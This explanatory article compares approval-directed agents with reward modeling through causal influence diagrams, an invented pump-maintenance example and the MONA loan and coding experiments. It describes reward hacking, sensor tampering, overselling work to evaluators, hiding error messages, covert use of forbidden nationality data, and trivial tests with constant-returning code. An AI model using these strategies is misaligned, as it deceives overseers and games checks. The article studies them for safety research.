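# Approval-directed agents and reward modeling: how the timing of feedback changes which looks safer

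## The two training schemes and the diagrams used to compare them

Approval-directed agents and reward modeling are two proposals for building AI systems that act on human judgment instead of a goal written down by a programmer. At each step, an approval-directed agent takes the action its evaluator would rate highest. Under reward modeling, developers train a model of human feedback and then train an agent to score highly on that model. Both proposals address the problem that nobody can write a formula for success at most everyday tasks, though people can usually tell good work from bad. An evaluator can give an approval rating before the agent acts, based on what they expect to happen, whereas feedback for a reward model normally comes afterward and is based on what the evaluator has seen.

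Researchers often compare such schemes with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of the things an agent could affect to get a higher score. In these diagrams, approval-direction tends to look safer than reward modeling. Whether it is safer depends largely on when the feedback is given.

### Judging actions and judging outcomes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. He later summarized the rule in *Abstract approval-direction*, published on Arbital, a website for explanatory essays. The agent picks the action $a$ that maximizes $V(a)$, the extent to which the human operator would consider $a$ a good action "upon reflection". For example, an assistant ordering dinner for a household could order from the Thai place, try the new pizzeria, or ask what people feel like. It predicts how the person in charge would rate each option after thinking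 it over, and takes the option with the highest predicted rating. If the pizza then arrives cold, that affects the choice only to the extent that the evaluator would have foreseen it.

Approval direction is attractive partly because it keeps the evaluator's job manageable. To judge an action well enough, the evaluator needs to know only what the agent knows. Christiano's example in Arbital is a pair of boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The evaluator does not need to find out where the diamond is, only which box is the better bet given the agent's evidence and the time it has to think. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano concedes that systems of this kind, which he calls "act-based", have only as much foresight as their users. The users must be roughly the intellectual peers of the systems, though they may take days over a decision that the system makes in seconds, and may consult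 other such systems. Arbital lists three kinds of act-based system: approval-directed agents; imitation learners, which take the action the user would tell them to take; and narrow value learners, which take the action the user would prefer.

In reward modeling, the user gives feedback after the agent acts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) splits the problem of getting an agent to do what its user intends into learning a reward function from the user's feedback and using reinforcement learning to train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that scores highly on it. In the dinner example, the household would eat first and rate the evening afterwards. A reward model learns from those ratings to score any evening, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to place orders that lead to high-scoring evenings. The two kinds of training run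 at the same time, so people keep giving feedback while the assistant acts on what the model has learned so far.

The scheme is based on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. The household can judge that Tuesday's dinner worked without knowing whether the reason was the restaurant, the hour or the decision to skip the starters. The agent has to work out which earlier actions led to a later result, which is known as the credit assignment problem. This allows it to find solutions that no user would have suggested. Leike and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against all human advice and which turned the game in its favor.

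The two schemes differ in both the timing of feedback and the optimization horizon. An evaluator gives foresight feedback based on what they expect an action to lead to, and hindsight feedback after seeing the action's real or simulated results. The optimization horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count when training reinforces an action. An approval-directed agent has a horizon of one step, which makes it "myopic", while an agent under reward modeling usually has a longer one. Using a learned model does not distinguish the schemes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method with much the same aim as Christiano's proposal. The method reinforces each action only for its immediate reward, which includes the evaluator's estimate of how useful the action will prove later. In *MONA*, a learned reward model can supply this estimate, provided that the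 model does not draw on what the action actually led to.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

In a causal influence diagram, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its objective (the quantity it maximizes, which most papers call utility or reward), and circles, or chance nodes, for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first may causally affect the second. Dotted arrows, called information links, point into decisions and show what the agent can observe before it chooses. As *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) explains, a policy can therefore make a decision depend only on nodes that have an information link into it. A directed path is a chain of arrows that can be followed from tail to head.

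*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains the use of these graphs with the example of a lecturer who has to decide whether to put a lecture online and who cares about the students' test results. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the decision can't affect illness. The lecturer also knows the reviews of a recent paper, which are unaffected by the decision and have no effect on the results. So the lecturer has a reason to influence attendance, as a means to better results, but no such reason to influence illness or the reviews.

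The general rule is that a diagram admits a control incentive on a variable $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to the objective that passes through $X$:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

Behind the picture stands a definition in terms of expected utility. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility that would result if the agent kept its actual decision but $X$ took the value that it would have had under some other decision $d$. In the lecture case, this is the test performance of a class taught in the hall, with the attendance that an online lecture would have drawn. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, one can find a situation $pa_D$ that has some chance of occurring and an alternative decision $d$ such that

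$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa_D]$$

In words, the decision's effect through $X$, taken on its own, affects how well the agent does. Carey and colleagues proved that the definition matches the graphical criterion for diagrams with a single decision. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the same criterion under the name "instrumental control incentive". They point out that the restriction to one decision is less limiting than it seems, because choosing a whole policy for a many-step task can be treated as one decision.

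A diagram that admits an incentive shows only that the incentive is possible, because an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another. If every student attends whatever the lecturer does, the diagram still contains the path through attendance, but the incentive is gone. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues hold in the reward-tampering paper that one can use a diagram to rule out such incentives but never to establish that they are present. Even where an incentive exists, the agent may not act on it. The analysis assumes an agent that is "smart enough", as Carey and colleagues put it, to do what helps it attain its goals. The structure of a graph also doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger.

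An agent can also change a variable it has no incentive to control, as a side effect of pursuing something else. For example, a dinner assistant with no incentive to control anyone's health may still harm it. A missing path in the diagram rules out only influence that serves as a means to reward.

### The two graphs and the usual ranking

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the best-known safety proposals of the time in this notation. It has no separate diagram for approval-directed agents, but one sentence assigns act-based agents the causal structure of supervised learning, the standard way of training a classifier on labeled examples. In that graph, the system receives a question and gives an answer, and its reward depends on the answer and the correct label. No arrow runs from the answer to the label because the process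 that produces the labels does not depend on the answer.

The same diagram can describe approval if the question stands for the situation, the answer for the action, and the label for the evaluator's opinions of all available actions, formed before the agent chooses. The agent's choice then only selects which of these existing ratings it receives. The only path from action to reward is direct and passes through neither the evaluator's opinions nor the later state of the world, so the graph rules out a control incentive on either.

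The reward-modeling graph runs over many steps. At step $i$ the world is in state $S_i$, the agent takes action $A_i$, and the evaluator produces feedback data $D_i$. Everitt and colleagues define the reward and the data as

$$R_i = M(S_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1}), \qquad D_i = G(S_1, A_1, \dots, S_i, A_i; \Theta^H)$$

Here $M$ is the reward model, trained on all earlier feedback. $G$ is the process that turns past events into feedback, and $\Theta^H$ stands for the evaluator's preferences, which the agent does not observe.

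Start from the first action and follow the arrows. One path runs $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$: the action changes the world, and the reward model scores the new state. That is the path everybody wants the agent to use. Another runs $A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to R_3$. Here the action changes the world, the changed world changes the feedback, and the feedback changes how the model scores the state after that. By the criterion, this graph admits a control incentive on the feedback data. A dinner assistant might spend its first week ordering dreadful food, so that the household comes to rate a plain sandwich highly and good scores come cheap from then on. Whether such a plan would pay is a matter of numbers that the graph does not contain. The possibility is there, though, and influence over the feedback that serves to raise the reward is what the literature calls feedback tampering. (No arrow leads into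 $\Theta^H$, so the graph treats the household's underlying tastes as fixed. Only their expression in the ratings can move.)

The two graphs support the usual ranking, in which approval-direction looks safer. The reward modeling graph allows incentives to influence later states and the evaluator's feedback, while the approval-direction graph, drawn as supervised learning, allows neither. Farquhar and colleagues prove a related result about horizons. When their myopic agent takes an action, it has control incentives on the state and rewards of the current step but none on those of later steps, because later rewards do not enter its objective. An agent under ordinary RL, which credits each action with all later rewards in the episode, has control incentives on the current step and every later one. Given what diagrams can and cannot establish, the absence of incentives on later steps is the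 more reliable part of the theorem.

### The arrow from the action to the evaluator

All of this depends on there being no arrow from the action to the label, but an action can usually influence a real person's approval of it. Under the 2019 paper's modeling rule, a directed path belongs between two nodes if and only if changing the first from outside could change the second. When an evaluator reads a proposed action before rating it, the proposal's wording, its confidence and what it leaves out can all change the rating. A more accurate graph therefore has a path from the action through the evaluator's judgment to the reward, and so a control incentive on the judgment.

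Christiano accepts this on Arbital. He says the system has an incentive to manipulate only when its actions are shown to a human, not when it carries them out. But optimization can then produce actions that distort a person's judgment just by being seen, and he reports that some safety researchers consider this fatal to the idea. Farquhar and colleagues likewise concede that an agent trained with their method still has an incentive to make a rater believe that an action will turn out well. Their method is meant to remove multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions earn a high reward for unwanted behavior only by working together. Single-step reward hacking, where one action is enough, remains. For example, the dinner assistant no longer gains from a week of bad food, but it still gains from describing the pizzeria very favorably.

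The path from action to reward can also pass through the state of the world. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts share prices online. It predicts that a company's stock will be worth nothing in a week, traders believe it, the company goes bankrupt, and the system receives full reward for its accuracy. The graph is that of supervised learning with one added arrow, from the answer to the state that serves as the label, and this arrow is enough to create an incentive to influence the state. One remedy is to score the predictor as if nobody had read its answer. The same problem can arise with approval if the person in charge waits until the food has arrived before rating the order. The path then runs from the action through the state of the world to the judgment and on to the reward, so the agent may have a reason to influence whatever the evaluator will look at.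 The agent still optimizes a single step, but the favorable graph no longer applies because the rating comes later.

### What "safer" means

"Safer" has two meanings in this comparison, and a scheme can be safer in one sense but not the other. In the first sense, which the diagrams address, a scheme is safer if it gives the agent fewer incentives to control things that nobody wants it to control, such as the evaluator's judgment, the feedback data or a sensor. In the second sense, a scheme is safer if an agent that optimizes its objective well produces better results, judged by what people wanted and not by the recorded score.

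Suppose a pizzeria has an appealing menu but bad pizza. An approval-directed assistant will keep ordering there as long as the evaluator judges by the menu, even without any tampering. An assistant trained with reward modeling would find out that the pizza is bad after the first delivery, but it could also get high scores for sandwiches by spending a week lowering the evaluator's expectations. Foresight feedback protects against this manipulation but does little about an evaluator who misjudges the pizza. Farquhar and colleagues expect their method to earn less reward than ordinary RL almost by definition. They also expect something like Move 37 to be hard or impossible to reach with it, since the evaluator would have had to approve the move in advance. In 2025, they advised against using the method on the systems of the day, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

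The condition that the agent optimizes well matters because a weak agent may never discover that it can influence its evaluator. In an experiment with such an agent, the scheme with the worse incentives can easily produce the better dinners.

*MONA* comes closest to a complete comparison. It contains diagrams for both horizons, the theorem, and an experiment in which the evaluator's approval depends on outcomes. However, its baseline is ordinary RL with the same rewards, not a reward model that keeps learning from feedback the agent can affect. The rest of the evidence has to come from papers that each vary one assumption, such as when the evaluator gives feedback or whether an action can corrupt that feedback. These papers use different agents and measures of success, so a ranking that holds in one may not hold in another.

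## A numerical example in which the order flips

This example and its numbers are invented. The agent, the task and the measure of success stay fixed, and only the feedback changes. Suppose a maintenance agent looks after a pump and can choose one of four plans. It can repair the pump properly. It can replace a lot of cheap parts, which does a little good and exploits an error in a reward model that learned to treat new parts as a sign of a good repair. It can skip the repair and block the vibration sensor, so that the pump seems to run perfectly. Or it can do a poor job and oversell it to the person in charge.

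| Plan | True value | Forecast without a pitch | Forecast after the agent's pitch | Sensor reading afterward | Score from the frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair properly | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Exploit the reward model's error (cheap parts) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Block the sensor | −5 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Oversell a poor job | −1 | 2 | 9 | −1 | 0 |

The true value is what the plan would be worth to the pump's owner if they knew everything about it. The evaluator makes both forecasts before any work starts, the first from a plain description of the plan and the second after the agent has argued for it. The sensor reading uses the same scale. The last column is the score a reward model gives the agent's work log, without using the sensor. Developers trained this model earlier on human feedback and then froze it, so the agent can't change it.

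Each plan counts as a single decision under both schemes, so the optimization horizon has no effect, and any difference in the results comes from the score that the agent maximizes. The agent correctly predicts every number in the relevant column and takes the plan with the highest one.

### What the agent chooses

Under reward modeling, the scores are 6, 7, 0 and 0. The agent replaces cheap parts, and the owner gets a true value of 2.

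For approval, the answer depends on when the evaluator gives the rating and on what they have seen or heard by then. Christiano's definition leaves this open. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the resources he lets the evaluator draw on, at least hypothetically, include "the benefit of hindsight". All four of the following arrangements therefore count as approval-direction:

- **Approval before outcomes, without a pitch.** The ratings are 6, 3, 1 and 2. The agent repairs the pump, for a true value of 6.
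- **Approval before outcomes, after a pitch.** The ratings are 6, 3, 1 and 9. The agent oversells a poor job, for a true value of −1.
- **Approval after reading the sensor.** The evaluator takes the reading at face value, so the ratings are 6, 2, 10 and −1. The agent blocks the sensor, for a true value of −5.
- **Approval after a tamper-proof reading.** The reading now equals the true value whatever the agent does, so the ratings are 6, 2, −5 and −1. The agent repairs the pump, for a true value of 6.

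The frozen reward model yields 2. Approval does better than that by 4 in the first and fourth arrangements, but worse by 3 in the second and by 7 in the third.

### Which arrow makes the difference

When the evaluator rates the plans without a pitch, all four ratings exist before the agent chooses, and the only path from plan to reward is the direct one. Letting the agent argue its case adds a path:

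$$\text{plan} \to \text{pitch} \to \text{judgment} \to \text{reward}$$

The new arrow into the evaluator's judgment changes only the oversold job's rating, which rises from 2 to 9, but that moves approval from 4 ahead to 3 behind. Farquhar and colleagues allow such a pitch in their training method, where the agent may explain why its action is a good idea before the evaluator rates it. They warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

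The two forecast columns also correspond to a distinction that *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 blog post, takes from the researcher Abram Demski. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's method for building such agents.) An agent that maximizes the output of a human evaluation has reason to manipulate the human. If the human as they are now judges the plans instead, a plan to brainwash them generally scores badly, because they have not yet been brainwashed. In the pump example, the evaluator rates the whole plan, including the overselling, at 2 before hearing the pitch and at 9 once it has worked on them.

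Waiting for the sensor gives the agent two routes to a high rating:

$$\text{plan} \to \text{pump} \to \text{reading} \to \text{judgment} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{plan} \to \text{sensor} \to \text{reading} \to \text{judgment} \to \text{reward}$$

The owner wants the agent to take the route through the pump. In their reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues analyze routes like the one through the sensor as tampering with the input to the reward function. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. They add that the incentive to tamper is weaker when the agent relies on the same observations as the reward function. A maintenance agent that needed the vibration sensor for its own work would have some reason to leave it clear.

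Making the sensor tamper-proof deletes the arrow from plan to sensor, and approval goes from 7 behind to 4 ahead. The evaluator still waits for the result, so the harm came from the agent's ability to alter what the evaluator will look at, not from the delay itself. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) relies on a similar contrast between a person's forecast, which an AI's output can shape, and facts that a simulation supplies independently of that output. Farquhar and colleagues, on the other hand, list ways of constructing approval in roughly decreasing order of safety, from predicted outcomes to observed ones. Our example fits that order only when the sensor can be blocked. But part of their concern is that training on outcomes can find strategies too hard for people to understand, and the four familiar plans in our example include no such strategies.

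Whether the graph shows the harmful arrow depends on how finely the modeler draws it. Everitt and colleagues note in their 2019 comparison of safety frameworks that a modeler can usually merge several variables into one node or split them. If a single node stands for both the pump and its sensor, the blockable and tamper-proof arrangements have the same graph, running from plan to state to judgment to reward, even though their results are −5 and 6.

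The reward model fails along the path the developers intended, from the plan to the work log to the score, without any extra arrow. Replacing cheap parts gets its score of 7 along that path. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from tampering. An agent can game a reward function by going to states to which the function assigns too much reward, without influencing the function or its inputs.

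Freezing the model does cut a path in the 2019 reward-modeling graph, through which actions can change later feedback and thereby the model. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues make a similar change to a content recommender. They reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, rather than for actual clicks, so the system gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. For this to work, the model must predict what the user would have clicked if earlier posts had not changed their opinions. Freezing a model protects it from the agent's later influence but doesn't correct the errors it already has.

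So neither the frozen reward model nor early approval without a pitch gives the agent a reason to influence the evaluator or the sensor. Their outcomes still differ by 4 in true value, because the reward model overrates cheap parts by 5 while the evaluator overrates them by only 1. A real evaluator might not do better than the reward model. The 2026 post observes that no human could inspect the enormous number of plans an AI considers, so a learned substitute would have to do most of the judging, and it may judge plans differently from the person it imitates. If it learned from the same data as the reward model and made the same error, the agent would replace cheap parts under either scheme.

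### Changing the reward model instead

So far only the form of approval has changed. Suppose that developers now connect the reward model to the blockable sensor, so that its score is the sensor's reading. The scores become 6, 2, 10 and −1, and the agent blocks the sensor, for a true value of −5. This change lets the plan affect the score through the sensor's reading. The table compares each form of approval with both reward models. A positive number means that approval gives the better result.

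| When the evaluator gives approval | True value of the chosen plan | Lead over the frozen reward model | Lead over the reward model that reads the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before outcomes, without a pitch | 6 | +4 | +11 |
| Before outcomes, after a pitch | −1 | −3 | +4 |
| After reading the sensor | −5 | −7 | 0 |
| After a tamper-proof reading | 6 | +4 | +11 |

Approval before outcomes without a pitch now beats reward modeling by 11 instead of 4, though nothing about it has changed. Approval after a pitch used to lose to reward modeling and now beats it, even though its agent still oversells a poor job. Approval after reading the sensor ties with reward modeling because both agents block the sensor. If the developers gave the reward model the tamper-proof reading, its agent would repair the pump, and no form of approval in the table could do better than tie with it.

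The order therefore depends on which two graphs are compared. Early approval without a pitch comes out 11 ahead of a reward model on a blockable sensor, but approval on the blockable sensor comes out 11 behind a reward model on the tamper-proof one. Either result could be reported as a comparison of approval-direction with reward modeling, so anyone arguing that one scheme is safer has to state what the agent can influence under each.

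### What depends on the chosen numbers

Two of the results hold for any numbers. If both schemes score the same plans by the same reading, their agents choose the same plan (unless two plans share the top score). This is why the schemes tie on the blockable sensor. And an agent that maximizes a reading equal to the true value always picks the best plan available.

The other results depend on the numbers. A proper repair scores 6 in every column, so a scheme goes wrong exactly when it scores some worse plan above 6. To cause this, the pitch must raise the forecast for the poor job by more than 4, the blocked sensor must read more than 6, and the reward model must overrate the cheap parts by more than 4. If the pitch raised the forecast only to 5, the arrow from pitch to judgment would remain, but the agent would still repair the pump. Large errors can also be harmless: without a pitch, the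 evaluator overrates blocking the sensor by 6 points, but this doesn't change the agent's choice because the resulting rating of 1 is still well below 6.

A short calculation limits how much the owner can lose. Let $V$ be a plan's true value and $S$ its score, and let $b$ be the best plan and $c$ the chosen one. The agent chose $c$, so $S(c) \geq S(b)$, and therefore

$$V(b) - V(c) \leq [S(c) - V(c)] + [V(b) - S(b)]$$

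The loss is at most the amount by which the scheme overrates the chosen plan plus the amount by which it underrates the best one. In the pump example, no scheme underrates the repair, so the upper bound is just the amount by which the scheme overrates the chosen plan. This bound is 5 for the cheap parts under the frozen reward model, 10 for the oversold job and 15 for the blocked sensor. The actual losses are 4, 7 and 11.

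The order can flip even when both graphs stay the same. Suppose the cheap parts damage the pump, so their true value is −3 instead of 2, while the forecasts and the frozen model's scores don't change. Every agent in the comparison with the frozen model still makes the same choice, but approval after a pitch, with a value of −1, now beats reward modeling by 2.

The evaluator's trust in the sensor also matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. An agent has to install graphics software and can hide error messages from an evaluator who sees only a log. When the log doesn't mention one of the packages, the evaluator assigns some probability to a failed installation with hidden errors, and otherwise assumes the agent never tried to install it. If that probability is low enough, hiding the errors gets the best feedback. Lang and colleagues calculated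 the threshold probability at which the agent should switch to installing the package with normal logging, and their trained agents switched at that threshold.

The pump has a similar threshold. Suppose that on seeing a reading of 10, the evaluator gives probability $p$ to a blocked sensor and a pump worth −5, and otherwise believes the reading. The expected rating is

$$10(1-p) - 5p = 10 - 15p$$

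This falls below 6 once $p$ exceeds 4/15, or about 27 percent, and the agent then repairs the pump. The doubt changes the agent's choice only if it falls on the suspicious reading in particular. If the evaluator doubted a reading of 6 equally, the proper repair would get $6 - 11p$, and blocking the sensor would still score higher for every $p$ below 1.

The example also involves no chance. When outcomes are uncertain, a badly chosen rating scale can lead the agent to choose badly even if the evaluator is perfectly informed. Christiano describes an agent that thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes the evaluator knows whether it will. If the evaluator gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. He proposes that the evaluator penalize actions that were risky given what the agent knew, or give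 ratings that reflect how bad each outcome would be.

Early approval without a pitch and approval after a tamper-proof reading tie at 6 only because the evaluator recognizes the best available plan. An unfamiliar repair with a true value of 9, which the evaluator forecasts at 4, would break the tie. An agent rated in advance would still choose the ordinary repair, while one rated on the tamper-proof reading would choose the new repair and do better by 3. Christiano concedes this limit on foresight. An honest explanation of the new repair might raise its forecast from 4 to 9, but the evaluator would have to listen to pitches, and the oversold job would then score 9 too.

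## Loan applications: approval computed from outcomes

The pump example used invented numbers, but a similar reversal has occurred in trained language models. Farquhar and colleagues gave a model the task of deciding loan applications without regard to nationality. Nationality did not affect its decisions when approval came from a rater who judged each step without looking at results, but it did when approval came from a simulated result. The model had an optimization horizon of one step in both cases.

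### The one-step objective

The training method is MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a formal version of Christiano's approval-direction. It is easiest to understand next to the objective it replaces. In state $s_i$, an agent under ordinary RL looks for the action $a$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-i}\, r_T\right]$$

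The first term is the reward for the current step. The second is everything the agent expects to collect afterward, up to the last step $T$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that can make later rewards count for less. MONA deletes the second term and puts the evaluator's forecast in its place:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the task, and $r^A$ is the approval, the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

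Suppose the maintenance agent orders a new seal for a leaking pump. It gets no reward that day because the pump still leaks. Under ordinary RL, the agent learns that ordering was a good idea when the pump runs again the next week and the resulting reward is credited to the order. Under MONA, it learns this only if the evaluator rated the order highly. To train a model with MONA, developers split each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run a standard training algorithm on those steps.

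Approval can come from a hand-written rule, a person's scores, another AI system, or a research project that takes months, as long as the approval doesn't depend on what the action led to.

An agent trained like this can outperform the expert its feedback is based on. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would collect after that action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent then expects at least as much reward as the expert from every state, whereas a perfect imitator would only match the expert.

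### Why later steps drop out of the objective

Theorem 3.1 in *MONA* is the result about control incentives that came up in the comparison of the two graphs. Its proof uses the path criterion from *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, and looks for chains of arrows from the decision to the objective. In the diagrams for the theorem, $s_i$ stands for the state that action $a_i$ brings about. Under ordinary RL, every later reward is part of the objective, so for each step $j$ from $i$ onward there is a chain

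$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j$$

The diagram therefore admits a control incentive on every state from $s_i$ to $s_T$ and every reward from $r_i$ to $r_T$. Under MONA, only two chains end in the objective for step $i$:

$$a_i \to s_i \to r_i^I \qquad\qquad a_i \to s_i \to r_i^A$$

This leaves control incentives on $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ but on nothing later, because no chain through a later state or reward leads to anything the agent maximizes when it chooses $a_i$.

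Since $r_i^A$ is on the list, the incentive to impress the evaluator remains.

Removing an incentive does not guarantee good behavior either. An evaluator might approve of the first step in a long reward hack for unrelated reasons. A MONA agent could then take that step and find a short way to exploit the resulting position. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they consider stumbling on a hack much less dangerous than searching for one.

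More important for the loan experiment, the proof relies on a diagram in which nothing later than $s_i$ feeds into the approval. Adding one arrow, from $s_{i+1}$ to $r_i^A$, creates a new chain:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to r_i^A$$

By the same criterion, the diagram now admits a control incentive on $s_{i+1}$, even though the horizon is still a single step.

### The loan task

The agent, a copy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, first reads each application and rewrites it as a summary of the relevant facts, which should leave out the applicant's nationality. The same agent then sees only its summary and answers "accept" or "reject". A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash rates each summary from 0 to 10 for how far it discusses or hints at nationality, and a rating of 10 takes one point from the agent. The agent gets +1 if its decision matches the recorded answer and −1 if it doesn't.

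Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications by computer and deliberately biased the answers. They drew incomes at random and set each applicant's expenses slightly above or below their income. The answer on file started as "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise. They then flipped a random 30 percent of the answers. Finally, they made every applicant with "accept" on file Welsh and every applicant with "reject" on file English. The correct decision therefore matches the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and always matches nationality.

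An agent that goes by nationality can score a perfect 1 on the decisions. Without nationality, the best available rule is to follow the cash flow, which on average earns

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The task's designers want the agent that scores 0.4. The reward is wrong by design, much like the sensor reading that the maintenance agent could drive up to 10. An agent that scores well above 0.4 must be using the forbidden information.

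Both training methods received the same rewards: the monitor's penalty after the first step and the decision score after the second. They differed only in how they assigned credit. Ordinary RL trained summaries on both the penalty and the decision score that followed, while MONA trained summaries only on the penalty and decisions only on the decision score. The penalty served as approval here, since avoiding talk of nationality matters only indirectly to an unbiased decision.

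### What the two agents learned

Across five random seeds for each method, the agents trained with ordinary RL rose above 0.4, while the MONA agents leveled off at about 0.4. The monitor flagged almost nothing in either case, and average penalties stayed below 0.002 points out of a possible 1.

To check that nationality caused the difference, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on applications, kept the recorded answers the same, and ran the agents on them. An agent that ignores nationality should score the same. One that relied on it completely would fall from 1 to −1, because it would get every case wrong. The ordinary RL agents lost much of their score, while the MONA agents' score barely changed.

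This test is close to a standard definition of fairness. Everitt and colleagues call a policy "counterfactually fair" if its decisions would have the same probabilities had a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, been different. With real people, this is hard to test by editing a form, because someone of another nationality might also have had a different education or income. In the loan data, nationality was added to each application last and nothing else in the file depends on it, so changing that one word is enough. Everitt and colleagues also show that an objective makes every optimal policy counterfactually unfair exactly when the attribute has a "response incentive", which means that every optimal policy responds to it. With the answers recorded in this data, any policy that gets a perfect decision score has to respond to nationality.

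The monitor's penalty does not seem to have taught the ordinary RL agent to hide its use of nationality. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The results were much the same, with the agent still using nationality without mentioning it. They suspect that the model was already disinclined to bring up nationality before this training began.

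The accident also limits what the experiment shows about approval. If almost no summary drew a penalty, the approval signal hardly varied, and the MONA agent could learn almost nothing from it in the first step. Its summaries stayed clean because the decision score never counted toward their reward. The experiment is good evidence that a short horizon removes a bad incentive, but it shows little about how well an evaluator's forecasts can guide an agent through a task whose first step is hard.

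Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether the ordinary RL agent's strategy spanned both steps. They gave the agents' summaries to a frozen model, let it make the decisions, and measured how much the score fell. MONA's score fell by about half, because the trained agent had become better at deciding than the frozen model. For ordinary RL, the loss was small at first and grew during training until it was similar to MONA's. This means that early in training the summaries produced most of the score even when the frozen model made the decisions, and that the agent's summaries and decisions came to depend on each other only later.

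The ordinary RL agent got the higher recorded score on loan decisions, and was worse only by the rule that nationality shouldn't count, which the designers imposed separately from the score. A companion experiment with ten seeds measured true quality directly. In it, the agent wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The ordinary RL agent ended up repeating one trivial test ten times and submitting code that returned a constant. MONA got a lower recorded score, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests not used in training. So MONA was also safer in the second sense, that of getting better results by the standard people actually care about.

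Both experiments compare approval-direction with ordinary RL on the same step rewards, not with reward modeling. In the loan task, the answers on file were fixed and the monitor was frozen, so neither agent could influence later feedback. A learned reward model could have changed the result in either direction. One trained on complete applications would probably have picked up the nationality rule, and an agent trained on it would have had the same reason to use nationality. One trained on applications with the nationality removed could have found nothing better than the cash-flow rule, so ordinary RL would have had nothing to gain from using nationality.

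### Approval from a frozen model's completion

Forecasting is hard work for an evaluator, and there is a tempting shortcut. After the agent writes its summary, a frozen model can finish the task by making the loan decision, and the score of that decision can serve as approval for the summary:

$$r^A(\text{summary}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{score of the frozen model's decision} \mid \text{summary}\right]$$

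This looks safe because the agent's later self does not make the decision that counts, so the agent can no longer set up a scheme in the first step for its later self to complete. Farquhar and colleagues agree that the frozen model removes that incentive, but it leaves the agent with a reason to influence the frozen model instead.

They trained MONA agents with this kind of approval and compared them with agents whose approval came from a language model rater. When approval came from the frozen model's completions, the forbidden information leaked through the summaries and influenced the decisions again. Changing only the nationality on an application changed the results, as it had under ordinary RL.

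The numbers in the task explain why. A summary that contains only the applicant's finances can earn an average approval of at most 0.4, because that is the best the frozen model can do with it. A summary that somehow leads the frozen model to the answer on file every time earns 1. An agent that looks a single step ahead will prefer the second, since the payoff from the later step now arrives as part of the reward for the first. In the diagram, the new chain is

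$$\text{summary} \to \text{frozen model's decision} \to \text{score} \to \text{approval}$$

and it admits a control incentive on the frozen model's decision.

Farquhar and colleagues describe this as the return of multi-step reward hacking. That label is debatable, because the frozen model takes the second step and the agent in training needs only one well-chosen action. When they analyzed the early phase of ordinary RL, where the summaries also influenced a frozen decision-maker, they called that strategy "single-step". Under either label, MONA's short horizon gives no protection once approval depends on how another model completes the task.

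### Six ways of building approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing the approval, including the frozen model, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Approval produced by methods further down the list depends more on the consequences of the agent's action.

| Source of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| 1. The evaluator predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and rates whether the action helps with that. | The agent can't use any plan that the evaluator couldn't complete alone. |
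| 2. The evaluator predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. | The agent can't use plans whose value the evaluator doesn't see. |
| 3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a hired research team, makes one of these two forecasts. | The predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that the agent will get it in an unwanted way. |
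| 4. The evaluator finishes the task, in a realistic simulator or for real, and bases the approval on the score. | The agent can nudge the evaluator into completing a reward hack unawares. |
| 5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the evaluator rates the consequences. | If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are much the same as under ordinary RL. |
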